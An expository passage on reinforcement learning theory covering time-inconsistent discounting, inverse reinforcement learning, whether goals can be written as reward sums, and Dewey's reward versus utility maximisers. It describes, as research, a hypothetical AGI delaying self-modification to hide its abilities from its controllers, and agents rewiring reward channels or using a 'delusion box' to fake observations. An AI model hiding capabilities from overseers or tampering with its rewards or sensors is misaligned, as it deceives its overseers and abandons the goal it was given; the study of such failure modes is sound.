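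People's preferences can reverse in a similar way. Lattimore and Hutter cite a finding that many people prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but prefer \$100 today to \$110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic weights reproduce this reversal for any $\kappa$ above 0.1 per day.

The agent in the example changes its mind because the ratio between two weights changes. On Monday, Tuesday's weight is 1.5 times Wednesday's, and by Tuesday it is twice Wednesday's. The later reward is 1.875 times the earlier one, so waiting is better on Monday but not on Tuesday.

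Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent's weights are time consistent exactly when these ratios never change. For each age $k$ there must be a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \geq k.$$

In other words, each age's weights must be a rescaling of the first age's weights on the cycles still to come.

It is easy to see that such weights are consistent, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. For the converse, we can offer the agent a choice between a reward $x$ in cycle $s$ and a reward $y$ in a later cycle $t$, both still ahead of it at age $k$. At age 1 it prefers the later reward if $y/x$ is greater than $d^1_s/d^1_t$. At age $k$ it prefers the later reward if $y/x$ is greater than $d^k_s/d^k_t$. If these two ratios differ, we can choose $x$ and $y$ so that $y/x$ lies between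 them, and the two ages then disagree. A consistent agent must therefore keep the same ratio for every pair of future cycles, which means that one list is a multiple of the other. (The same kind of choice shows that a future cycle with weight 0 at one age must have weight 0 at the other.)

Many economic models use weights that depend only on the delay. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz showed that geometric weights are the only consistent ones of this type, and the theorem gives a short proof. Let $w_n$ be the weight of a reward $n$ cycles away. Cycle $n+2$ is $n+1$ cycles away at age 1 and $n$ cycles away at age 2, so the theorem requires

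$$w_n = \alpha_2\, w_{n+1} \quad \text{for every } n.$$

Each weight is therefore the previous one multiplied by $1/\alpha_2$, which is geometric discounting with $\gamma = 1/\alpha_2$.

A fixed lifetime passes the test because the agent uses the same list of weights at every age, so $\alpha_k = 1$. This is consistent with Strotz's result because the weights depend on more than the delay. With $m = 10$, a reward three cycles away counts in cycle 5 but not in cycle 8. The quadratic weights from the previous section pass for the same reason. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out, the reward $r_k$ has weight $\gamma_k$ whatever the current cycle. An agent with such weights may still act differently as it ages, for instance by investing early and harvesting late, but it planned to do so from the start.

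A group can be inconsistent even if each of its members is consistent. *A New Class of Problems in the Calculus of Variations* (2015) notes that people with constant but different discount rates may have a collective rate that isn't constant. For example, the average weights of two people with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 are 1, 0.7, 0.53 and 0.427 for delays of 0 to 3 cycles. The ratio of each weight to the one before rises (0.70, 0.76, 0.81), so the weights aren't geometric. The group may revise its plans if it recalculates this average from the present in every cycle, but not if it calculates the weights once and attaches them to particular cycles.

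### Nearly consistent weights

Small inconsistencies do little harm. Consider an agent that follows its newest plan in every cycle. Lattimore and Hutter limit how much it loses, by the weights it had at age 1, compared with keeping to its first plan:

$$\text{loss} \leq \varepsilon + D_{1,T} + \sum_{k=1}^{T-1} D_{k,k+1}.$$

Here $D_{j,k}$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the weights of ages $j$ and $k$, from the later age onwards. $T$ is the earliest cycle at which the expected further reward under the first plan is at most $\varepsilon$.

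The bound covers rounding errors and plans that stop at some depth. Suppose an agent uses geometric weights with $\gamma = 0.95$ but always ignores rewards beyond the next 200 cycles. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most about 0.0013 out of a possible 19. If the agent considers only 10 cycles, the bound exceeds 19 and is uninformative. Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which the loss comes close to the bound.

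### What to do about a change of mind

An agent that will change its mind can ignore this, commit itself in advance, or plan around its later choices. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) calls these agents naive, pre-committed and sophisticated. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) compares them in a small example. An agent can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). It can also go home for a reward of 0, either at the start or after buying the membership. If hyperbolic discounting weights successive rewards by 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the full plan is worth $-1 - 8 + 10 = 1$ at the start. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth $-16 + 15 = -1$, so going home looks better.

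| Agent | What it does | Value by its weights at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Buys the membership, then goes home | −1 |
| Committed | Buys the membership and exercises | 1 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home at once | 0 |

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, regard time inconsistency as bad planning, because the agent mispredicts its own actions. They avoid it by giving the agent a fixed lifetime. Their description fits the naive agent, but the sophisticated agent predicts its actions correctly and still can't carry out the plan it likes best. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that time-inconsistent preferences aren't irrational by economists' standards, since an agent can rank its options coherently at each moment and still disagree with its future self.

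An agent does best by its present weights if it commits to its plan, provided that commitment is possible and has few drawbacks. For example, a person who wants to make sure they clean their room might promise to pay a roommate \$1,000 if they don't. Miller and Yampolskiy consider a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could rewrite its own utility function. The AGI could replace the weight $1/(1+n)$ for a reward $n$ cycles away with $1/(1+n+j)$, where $j$ is the number of cycles since the change. As a reward comes one cycle closer, $n$ falls by one and $j$ rises by one, so the reward's weight stays the same, which meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition. However, the AGI's makers might have blocked such changes, or the AGI might dislike making them. It might also delay them to hide its ability to rewrite itself from the people who control it.

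A committed agent has to keep track of time. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, the agent reaches a state where it can take a reward of 2 now or 3 one cycle later. If it begins its life there, the rewards are worth 2 and 1.5 to it, so it takes the 2. If it arrives after two cycles, they are worth 2/3 and 3/4 under its original weights, so it waits for the 3. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) criticises an earlier attempt to add hyperbolic discounting to deep reinforcement learning for overlooking the need for time-dependent policies. The paper's own time-consistent method learned faster and earned more reward.

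If the agent can't commit to a plan, it can treat its choices as a game with one player per cycle. Each player controls one action and judges the result by its own weights. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a policy from which no player would want to deviate alone, whatever the history. We can find one by backward induction if the lifetime is finite. Lattimore and Hutter prove that one also exists for an endless lifetime if the weighted value of distant rewards tends to zero.

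There may be several equilibria. In the payment example with a two-cycle window, a player waits if it expects the next player to take the payment. If it expects the next player to wait, it takes the payment itself, because anything later lies outside its window. One equilibrium is therefore to take the payment in odd cycles only, which yields 1/2, and another is to take it in even cycles only, which yields 2/3. If the last cycle $m$ is known, only one equilibrium remains, because the player in cycle $m$ takes the payment, the one before would wait, and so on back to the start. The agent gets 1/2 if $m$ is odd and 2/3 if $m$ is even.

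Sophistication doesn't necessarily raise the lifetime total. In ten cycles of harvest-or-invest, a sophisticated agent with a three-cycle window invests only in cycles 2, 5 and 8 and earns about 17.5 on average. In cycle 7, for example, it knows that it will invest in cycle 8, so it values harvesting now at 2.6 and investing now at 2.56. A naive agent with the same window and the same known end earns 85.9. Without a known end, the naive agent earns nothing. A sophisticated agent can then settle into repeatedly investing once and harvesting twice.

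*Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) makes a more basic objection to using this approach with moving windows. To predict tomorrow's action, the agent has to consider tomorrow's window, which ends one day later than today's. To do that, it has to predict the next day's action using a window that ends another day later, and so on without end, so the window no longer limits how far ahead the agent must plan.

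Economists have met the same difficulties in models of government. In Ekeland and Lazrak (2008), *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, each government maximises the discounted lifetime utilities of living and future generations. Generations drop out of the sum when they die, so successive governments disagree about the best plan. The resulting game has many equilibria, with a range of long-run capital levels, because the governments have no way to coordinate their expectations. Ekeland and Lazrak also mention a finite game, due to Peleg and Yaari, that has equilibria only if actions may depend on the history as well as the present state. Lattimore and Hutter see the problem of choosing between equilibria as another reason to use consistent weights.

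### Experiments with a Monte Carlo planner

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tested several discount functions in software in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*. Their agent already knew its environment, and it planned with the tree search that Veness and colleagues had used to approximate AIXI.

In each cycle, the agent could take an instant reward of 4 or make a step. A step gave no reward by itself, but six in a row earned 1,000. Taking an instant reward sent the agent back to the start. Over 200 cycles, always stepping earned 33,000, compared with 792 for always taking the instant reward. Lamont and colleagues counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from the plan the agent had made one cycle earlier.

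| Discount | Behaviour | Inconsistent actions |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 1 | Instant reward up to 0.4, erratic at 0.5, large reward from 0.6 | None |
| Hyperbolic, $\kappa$ from 1 to 3 | Instant reward up to 1.8, large reward above | 200 at $\kappa = 1.8$, otherwise none |
| Power, weight $t^{-1.01}$ for cycle $t$ | Instant reward for about 100 cycles, then more and more often the large one | None |

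At $\kappa = 1.8$, the agent planned in every cycle to take one more instant reward and then start stepping, so it never started. Lamont and colleagues call this eternal procrastination. They were somewhat surprised that the other values of $\kappa$ caused no inconsistent actions, but inconsistent weights only have to cause a change of plan in some environment.

Lamont and colleagues regard their results as consistent with the theory, but the results don't fit the formulas they give. In their hyperbolic formula a larger $\kappa$ means less patience, yet their agent became more far-sighted as $\kappa$ rose. Even at $\kappa = 3$, the reward of 1,000 on the sixth step is worth 62.5, while taking the instant reward six times is worth about 6.5. An exact planner would therefore start stepping towards the large reward at once for every $\kappa$ they tried. With geometric weights, it would switch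 to the large reward at $\gamma \approx 0.36$. With power weights, it would go for the large reward from cycle 1, when that reward is worth about 164 and the instant rewards less than 10. Errors in the search, or a difference between the code and the formulas, probably explain much of the agent's behaviour.

Hyperbolic weights can still cause endless procrastination in this environment. Suppose the large reward is 150 instead of 1,000, and an exact planner with $\kappa = 1.8$ looks ten cycles ahead, as theirs did. Taking one instant reward before stepping is then worth about 1.4 more than stepping at once. The planner faces the same comparison in every cycle, so it keeps taking the instant reward and never steps.

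### Reading values from inconsistent behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's rewards from their behaviour, and the result depends on the kind of discounting the researcher assumes. Someone who buys a gym membership and then goes home instead of exercising might value fitness but discount hyperbolically and naively, or they might be consistent and like owning the card. Most methods assume geometric discounting, although many behavioural studies suggest that hyperbolic discounting describes people better.

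Skalse and Abate show that knowing the discount isn't enough either, even with unlimited data. They study agents that choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones, in environments where every life ends within a fixed number of steps. They prove that in nearly all such environments, for any reward function, another reward function produces exactly the same behaviour but has a different best policy under geometric discounting. The only exception is when the observed agent's weight for a delay of one cycle equals $\gamma$.

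We can build such a rival for the gym example:

| Event | Rewards A | Rewards B |
|---|---|---|
| Go home at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the membership | −1 | 14 |
| Go home after buying | 0 | −30 |
| Exercise | −16 | −46 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 |

Rewards B subtract 30 from both options after buying and add 15 to buying itself. For an agent that gives the next cycle a weight of 1/2, these changes cancel at the start. After buying, both options are worse by the same amount, so the choice between them doesn't change. A naive agent therefore behaves the same under A and B, and so does a sophisticated one. With geometric discounting and $\gamma = 0.9$, however, the full plan is worth 8.9 under A and −3.1 under B. A helper advising this person as if they discounted geometrically would recommend the gym under A and going home under B, but it could not learn which is right by watching them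 in this environment.

The ambiguity doesn't matter for predicting what the same person will do in the same environment. Watching them in several environments might reduce the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work that combined information in this way, but it assumed geometric discounting. They also leave open which of the three kinds of agent resembles people most. Even a helper who knew the person's rewards would have to decide whether to respect the plan to exercise or the later choice to go home.

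People may also act against their preferences because they are still learning how to satisfy them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who tries to infer such a learner's rewards while watching it improve. The paper proves guarantees for some inference methods and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

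## Can every goal be written as a sum of rewards?

For an agent with a finite lifetime, a sum of rewards can express any goal that amounts to maximising an expected utility, provided each reward can depend on the whole history so far. If each reward depends only on the latest state and action, the sum cannot express some very simple goals. Much of reinforcement learning rests on the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004. According to this hypothesis, everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives.

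### Three kinds of score

A Markov reward $R(s_k, a_k)$ depends only on the present state and action, as in harvest-or-invest. A history-based reward $R(h_k)$ may depend on everything up to and including cycle $k$. A history utility function $U(h_m)$ assigns one number to the complete history at the end of the agent's life. In this section a history contains only actions and observations, so that all three kinds of score can be calculated from it.

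Suppose the designer of harvest-or-invest also wants the agent never to go two cycles without a harvest. A Markov reward that depends only on the stock and the latest action can't penalise a second investment in a row, but a history-based reward can. Hutter's model allows such rewards.

Being free to assign any utility to each complete history makes a goal much longer to write down. With 2 actions and 4 possible observations, a reward for the latest action and observation takes 8 numbers, while a utility for every complete history of ten cycles takes 8^10, or about a billion.

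### Choosing the same action twice

The smallest goal that separates these scores needs only two cycles and two actions, L and R. The utility is 1 if the agent chooses the same action both times and 0 otherwise. We can try to write this as a reward $f_1$ for the first action plus a reward $f_2$ for the second, and even let the two reward functions differ:

$$\begin{aligned} f_1(L) + f_2(L) &= 1 \\ f_1(R) + f_2(R) &= 1 \\ f_1(L) + f_2(R) &= 0 \\ f_1(R) + f_2(L) &= 0 \end{aligned}$$

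Adding the top two equations gives $f_1(L) + f_1(R) + f_2(L) + f_2(R) = 2$. Adding the bottom two gives the same sum on the left but 0 on the right, so no rewards can satisfy all four equations. Discounting doesn't help, because $f_2$ can already include any weight. Requiring only that LL and RR each earn more than either LR or RL doesn't help either, because LL and RR together earn as much as LR and RL together, whatever the rewards.

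A designer might settle for giving a reward of 1 for each L, which makes LL the best life. This works if there are no faults, but if a fault turns the first action into R, the agent still chooses L in the second cycle and ends with a utility of 0, when it could have had 1.

A history-based reward solves the problem by giving 1 in the second cycle if the agent repeats its first action. We could also add the previous action to the state, which would make the same reward Markov.

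### How often Markov rewards fail

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who writes a reward function to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each type, the paper gives a task and an environment for which no Markov reward can express the task. In one example, Bob should always move in the same direction on a grid, but may pick any direction. Another is the opposite of our goal, and requires Bob to choose different actions in two states.

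Some of these failures arise because the requirement is too strict. Suppose that every life except RR is acceptable in our two-cycle example. If LL, LR and RL must all earn the same total, RR has to earn that total too. But if they only have to earn more than RR, a reward of 1 for each L is enough, since LL then earns 2, LR and RL earn 1 each, and RR earns 0. Abel and colleagues therefore study both requirements.

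They also give an algorithm for finding rewards that express a given set of acceptable policies. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each state-action pair, weighted by how often the pair is expected to occur under that policy. Requiring one policy to have a higher value than another is therefore a linear inequality in the rewards, and linear programming can find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or show that none exist. They tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, rewards could not express some of the sets, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They caution that these trends may not hold in other environments.

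They also show that a task may have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments, but no single reward function that works in all of them. This matters to a designer who doesn't know where the agent will be used.

### From rewards to a utility and back

These failures disappear when rewards are history-based and the agent's lifetime is finite. *Utility versus Reward function* (Armstrong, 2018) proves that rewards and utilities are interchangeable under these conditions.

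Turning rewards into a utility only requires adding them up:

$$U(h_m) = R(h_1) + R(h_2) + \dots + R(h_m).$$

When the agent is about to act in cycle $k$, its first $k-1$ rewards are already fixed. Its expected utility is its expected future reward plus a constant, so the same policies maximise both.

For the other direction, we pick any policy $\rho$ as a reference. Let $W(h_k)$ be the expected utility if the agent has history $h_k$ and follows $\rho$ from then on. In each cycle, we pay the agent the change in this number:

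$$R(h_k) = W(h_k) - W(h_{k-1}).$$

The agent need not follow $\rho$ itself. Over a whole life, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} R(h_k) = W(h_m) - W(h_0) = U(h_m) - W(h_0).$$

The last step holds because the agent has no actions left after cycle $m$, so $W(h_m)$ is the utility of the history. $W(h_0)$ is the same whatever the agent does, so maximising the total reward is the same as maximising the utility. This is also true partway through the agent's life, when the future rewards add up to the final utility minus $W(h_{k-1})$, which is already fixed.

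Here are the payments for the same-action goal under two reference policies:

| Life | Utility | Payments if $\rho$ tosses a coin | Payments if $\rho$ always chooses L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | 0, then 1/2 | 0, then 0 |
| LR | 0 | 0, then −1/2 | 0, then −1 |
| RL | 0 | 0, then −1/2 | −1, then 0 |
| RR | 1 | 0, then 1/2 | −1, then 1 |

The totals are the utility minus 1/2 for the first reference policy and minus 1 for the second.

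Many other ways of assigning rewards would work too, such as giving zero reward until the last cycle and then a reward equal to the whole utility. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) discusses a related result on reward shaping, where a designer adds intermediate rewards to help an agent learn. A runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours might reward herself whenever she beats the previous day's time. Unless she also penalises slower days, she gets the most reward by alternating between slow and fast runs. The added rewards avoid this problem if each one equals the change in some running score, because gains and losses then cancel.

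The equivalence assumes that the agent gives all $m$ cycles equal weight. With the payments in the last column, an agent that looks only one cycle ahead would never start with R. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would value RR at −0.1 and LL at 0, although both have a utility of 1. The designer can correct for a known discount by dividing each payment by the weight the agent gives to that cycle.

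Armstrong adds that the expected values have to be exact, so he claims the equivalence only for agents that know all the logical consequences of their beliefs. This requirement is stricter than necessary if the utility depends only on the complete history. The intermediate values $W(h_k)$ then cancel even if they are wrong, as long as the number added in one cycle is the number subtracted in the next. But Armstrong defines utilities over possible worlds, which include facts the agent may never observe. The value added in the last cycle then has to be the expected utility given the history, and an error in it doesn't cancel. For example, if the goal is that a patient recovers and the agent sees only test results, that value depends on how probable recovery is given those results.

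### Where the equivalence breaks for endless lives

Bounded, discounted rewards still add up to a utility when the agent lives forever. Finding rewards that add up to a given utility is harder, because there is no last cycle in which a reward can make up the difference between the sum so far and the utility.

In Armstrong's counterexample, the utility is 1 if the agent chooses L in every cycle and 0 if it ever chooses R. If the reference policy always chooses R, following it from any history leads to a utility of 0, so $W$ and every reward are always 0. Every policy therefore receives the same total reward, even though always choosing L has a utility of 1 and any policy that is certain to choose R at some point has a utility of 0.

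This example works with a better reference policy. If $\rho$ always chooses L, the agent loses 1 the first time it chooses R, as it should. But some utilities can't be written as a sum of rewards at all. Suppose the utility is 1 if the agent chooses R infinitely often and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that some rewards had a running total that always tended to this utility. The agent could then choose R until the total rose above 2/3, switch to L until it fell below 1/3, switch back to R, and so on. Each switch would come after finitely many cycles, because the total would tend to 1 if the agent chose R forever and to 0 if it chose L forever. The agent would therefore choose R infinitely often, but the total would never converge, which contradicts the assumption.

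As a remedy, Armstrong requires that the utility "asymptotically ignores the future", meaning that what happens after a late enough cycle hardly affects it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* uses a similar condition to extend AIXI from reward sums to utilities for whole histories. It proves that a best policy exists for every continuous utility function, where continuity means that late cycles matter less and less.

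Even then, the rewards may have to grow without limit. Suppose that choosing R in cycle $k$ adds $0.95^k$ to the utility, so the utility never exceeds 19. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 needs a reward of $(0.95/0.9)^k$ for that choice, which is about 223 in cycle 100. If R adds $1/k^2$ instead, the rewards grow without limit for every discount factor below 1.

### Which goals allow simple rewards?

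*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) identifies exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. It describes a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories, without reference to any particular environment. In the table, $F$, $G$ and $J$ are such distributions.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any $F$ and $G$, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent |
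| Transitivity | If $F$ is at least as good as $G$, and $G$ at least as good as $J$, then $F$ is at least as good as $J$ |
| Independence | Mixing $F$ and $G$ with the same amount of $J$ doesn't change their order |
| Continuity | If $G$ lies between $F$ and $J$, some gamble between $F$ and $J$ is exactly as good as $G$ |
| Temporal $\gamma$-indifference | Putting the same experience in front of $F$ and $G$ multiplies the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that experience |

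The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in the 1940s that they hold exactly when the agent maximises the expected value of some utility $u$. These four axioms are enough for history-based rewards. The designer can set the reward in cycle $k$ to $u(h_k) - u(h_{k-1})$. This is Armstrong's construction without the reference policy, which is unnecessary here because $u$ is already defined on unfinished histories.

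The fifth axiom makes Markov rewards possible. Let $x$ be the experience of one cycle, that is, an action and an observation, and let $xF$ be the future $F$ with $x$ placed in front. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires

$$u(xF) - u(xG) = \gamma(x)\,[\,u(F) - u(G)\,], \qquad 0 \leq \gamma(x) \leq 1.$$

An experience may make the difference between two futures smaller, but it can't reverse their order. The same-action goal breaks this rule. After L, the future "L" is better than the future "R" by 1, but after R it is worse by 1. No nonnegative factors $\gamma(L)$ and $\gamma(R)$ can produce both results.

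Bowling and colleagues prove that all five axioms hold exactly when there are a Markov reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$ with

$$u(xh) = r(x) + \gamma(x)\,u(h).$$

The discount is therefore part of the goal. If $\gamma(x)$ is always 1, the agent maximises its undiscounted total reward, and a constant below 1 gives geometric discounting. An experience with $\gamma(x) = 0$ ends an episode, because no later reward counts.

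Hyperbolic discounting doesn't fit because no single factor applies to every cycle of delay. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, delaying a reward from the first cycle to the second multiplies its weight by 1/2, and from the second to the third by 2/3. Quadratic weights fail for the same reason, unless the agent observes the cycle number. The discount in cycle $k$ can then be $k/(k+2)$, which reproduces the quadratic weights.

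### The case against a fixed discount

Even preferences that look perfectly reasonable may need a discount that varies. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. The utilities are as follows:

| Starting path | Stay forever | Descend to the low path at once | Take one step, then descend |
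|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Middle | 0 | 80 | 70 |
| Low | 100 | – | – |

Suppose that a fixed discount factor $\gamma$ and a fixed reward for each kind of step produced these numbers. A step along the high path would have to earn $60 - 70\gamma$, because it turns a future worth 70 into one worth 60. A step along the middle path would have to earn $70 - 80\gamma$. The difference between staying high forever and staying on the middle path forever would then be

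$$\frac{(60 - 70\gamma) - (70 - 80\gamma)}{1-\gamma} = -10$$

for every $\gamma$ below 1. The high path would be worse by 10, when it should be better by 50.

A discount that depends on the path solves this. If each step on the high path earns 25 and has a discount factor of 0.5, staying there is worth $25/(1-0.5) = 50$, and taking one step before descending is worth $25 + 0.5 \times 70 = 60$. On the middle path, with a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 0.875, staying is worth 0 and taking one step before descending is worth 70.

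Pitis derives such variable discounts from seven axioms. His factors may exceed 1 if later rewards still fade in the long run, whereas Bowling and colleagues cap theirs at 1. Pitis also shows that for any fixed discount factor, some rewards give the best policy its correct value. But the cliff example shows that such rewards can rank the other policies wrongly, which matters for an agent that never finds the best one. In a finite life, a designer who allows rewards to depend on history can keep a fixed discount and still rank every policy correctly. Pitis's objection therefore applies to a fixed discount combined with rewards that depend only on the present step.

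### Goals that no sum of rewards captures

Some goals violate the first four axioms, so even history-based rewards can't express them. Safety requirements are an important example. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies agents for which any chance of a catastrophe, however small, is worse than every safe option. No finite penalty produces this preference. If the penalty is one million, the agent will accept a risk of just under one in a million to gain a reward of 1.

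Such a preference violates only continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues show that an agent can represent it with two numbers, the probability of staying safe and the expected utility if it does, and compare the second only when the first is equal. With suitable discounting in a finite MDP, there is still a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. They acknowledge that few goals in practice are so absolute, and that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known. In that case, a single reward is enough for a finite life because there are only finitely many deterministic policies. The differences in risk between them therefore have a smallest nonzero value, and a large enough penalty always outweighs the possible gains. A designer who doesn't know the environment can't calculate this penalty.

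Other goals violate independence. Suppose an agent values a gamble at its average total reward minus three times the variance. It prefers a certain total of 2 to a certain total of 1. Now suppose a coin toss gives a total of 1 on heads and one of these two options on tails. The agent prefers 1 on tails, because a certain total of 1 is worth 1, while an even chance of 1 or 2 has an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it is worth only 0.75. The value of a history then depends on which other histories might have happened, so no utility function over single histories can express this goal.

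Bowling and colleagues find the same problem in goals that maximise one expected reward while keeping another above a limit. A designer can express more goals by using several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a multidimensional Markov reward that picks it out. But Bowling and colleagues point out that the resulting preferences break at least one of their axioms.

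More recent work mostly studies preferences and goals that fall outside the axioms. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lets preferences depend on the past, so the same plan can have a different value after a traumatic history than after an elating one. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts Bowling and colleagues' theorem but argues that open-ended evolution is directed towards goals in another sense. A bacterium regulates its temperature and acidity within its lifetime, but the goal this serves operates across generations.

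### The same ranking from different sources

Abel and Ho compare rewards to a sentence's form and preferences to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and different reward functions can express the same preference, much as an active and a passive sentence can describe the same event. The choice of reward function still has practical effects. "Cook at home more" and "eat out less" are nearly the same goal, but the first is easier to plan for, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than every restaurant to avoid.

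Another practical difference is who calculates the score. Bowling and colleagues apply their theorem both to an agent that computes rewards from its own observations and to one that receives them from a designer, who may see more than the agent does. Suppose one agent scores the same-action goal by checking its own record of actions, while another waits for an overseer to type in the score. If the overseer makes no mistakes, both agents rank the four lives the same way. If the overseer starts typing 1 for every life, the second agent no longer has a reason to repeat its first action, but the first agent's goal is unchanged. The first agent is instead vulnerable to anyone who can edit its record or its scoring rule, possibly including the agent itself.

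## What should the agent's score be computed from?

A designer can compute an agent's score from the rewards it receives, from its whole history, or from a goal that the agent still has to learn. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) gave a formula for each, for agents with a finite lifetime. He was thinking of future machines far more intelligent than people, whose goals would largely decide whether people got what they value. He argued that if such machines maximised rewards, their goals would often conflict with ours, and he proposed agents that learn what to value instead.

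### Three formulas

In cycle $k$, each of Dewey's agents considers the complete histories $h_m$ that might follow an action $a_k$. It scores each history, weights the score by the history's probability, and takes the action with the highest sum:

| Agent | Sum that it maximises |
|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | $\sum_{h_m} P(h_m \mid h_{k-1} a_k)\,(r_k + \dots + r_m)$ |
| Utility maximiser | $\sum_{h_m} P(h_m \mid h_{k-1} a_k)\,U(h_m)$ |
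| Value learner | $\sum_{h_m} P(h_m \mid h_{k-1} a_k) \sum_U P(U \mid h_m)\,U(h_m)$ |

The probabilities $P(h_m \mid h_{k-1} a_k)$ cover the agent's own later actions as well as the percepts, so the agent has to predict its own behaviour. The utility maximiser has one fixed history utility function, which Dewey calls an observation-utility function. The value learner has a list of candidate utility functions and gives each a weight $P(U \mid h_m)$ that depends on the complete history. The value learner's designer doesn't have to know the right utility function, but has to specify what counts as evidence about it.

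As the previous section showed, rewards and history utilities can express the same goals when the lifetime is finite. But the agent may be able to influence the channel that delivers its rewards, whereas it calculates $U$ itself.

Dewey objects that rewards can only produce an agent whose goal is reward. If a designer who wants clean floors rewards the agent for them, clean floors become a means to reward, and a capable agent may find an easier means. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued earlier that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

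We can add such a shortcut to harvest-or-invest. A third action, "rewire", gives no reward itself but sets the reward signal to 4 in every later cycle, whatever the agent does. With $m = 3$ and a stock of 1, rewiring first yields $0 + 4 + 4 = 8$, compared with 3.2 for the best policy that never rewires. With $m = 2$ it yields 4, compared with 2. Only an agent with a single cycle left prefers to harvest, because it has no later cycle in which to receive the false rewards.

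A utility maximiser can ignore the reward signal. Suppose its $U$ adds up the stock shown on a display each time the agent harvests. If rewiring affects only the reward signal, the agent gains nothing by it and wastes a cycle. Dewey claims more generally that a utility maximiser won't tamper with its sensors or its own utility function, because it judges every future by its current $U$. The claims about sensors and the utility function need separate tests.

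### Faking the observations

Suppose that rewiring also makes the display show a stock of 4. Rewiring and then harvesting twice now produces a history with a utility of 8, so the utility maximiser tampers too. It is pursuing the goal it was given, but the designer wrote the utility function in terms of the display when they cared about the actual stock.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), study this problem with a hypothetical delusion box that every observation passes through before it reaches the agent. In each cycle the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box, which can replace the observation with anything. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. Ring and Orseau ask which of four agents, all modelled on AIXI, would use the box. They support their answers with arguments, not rigorous theorems.

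Their reward maximiser replaces its reward with 1, the highest possible value. Let $p$ be its probability that the environment contains a delusion box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects without using one. Using the box is worth more than $p$. Leaving it alone is worth less than $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if we assume that the agent would earn perfect rewards in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

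$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

For $\bar r = 0.5$, this threshold is 2/3. The box works in the same cycle the agent programs it, so even an agent with one cycle left has a reason to use it.

The goal-seeking agent is a more direct test of Dewey's claim about sensors, because its utility function is fixed. It gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each cycle of delay halves that value. If it can fake the observation in one cycle but needs four to reach the goal, it uses the box once $p$ exceeds $2^{1-4} = 1/8$. Without the penalty for delay, it would have less reason to hurry, but an agent with $m = 3$ still couldn't reach the goal in time and could score only by faking.

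A third agent, which tries to predict its next observation, programs the box to produce a predictable sequence. Both this agent and the goal-seeker stop receiving information about the world because they replace their observations. The reward maximiser only has to replace its reward, so it can keep learning about its surroundings.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent doesn't consistently use the box. Its utility is higher when its history was less probable under its prior, so it looks for observations that rule out many possible environments. It learns nothing about the world behind the box from faked observations. Ring and Orseau argue this for an agent that already knows its environment, and expect a learning agent to behave similarly. However, a designer who wants clean floors can't simply use a knowledge-seeking agent instead.

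Dewey's claim about sensors therefore depends on $U$. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that a utility function can depend on the agent's actions, which can prevent this kind of self-delusion. In our game, $U$ could exclude everything the display shows after a rewiring. Rewiring would then be worth 0 at the start, and the agent would go back to investing once and harvesting twice. This works for a game with three known actions, but in a richer environment the designer would have to recognise every sequence of actions that amounts to tampering, including those that only the agent has thought of.

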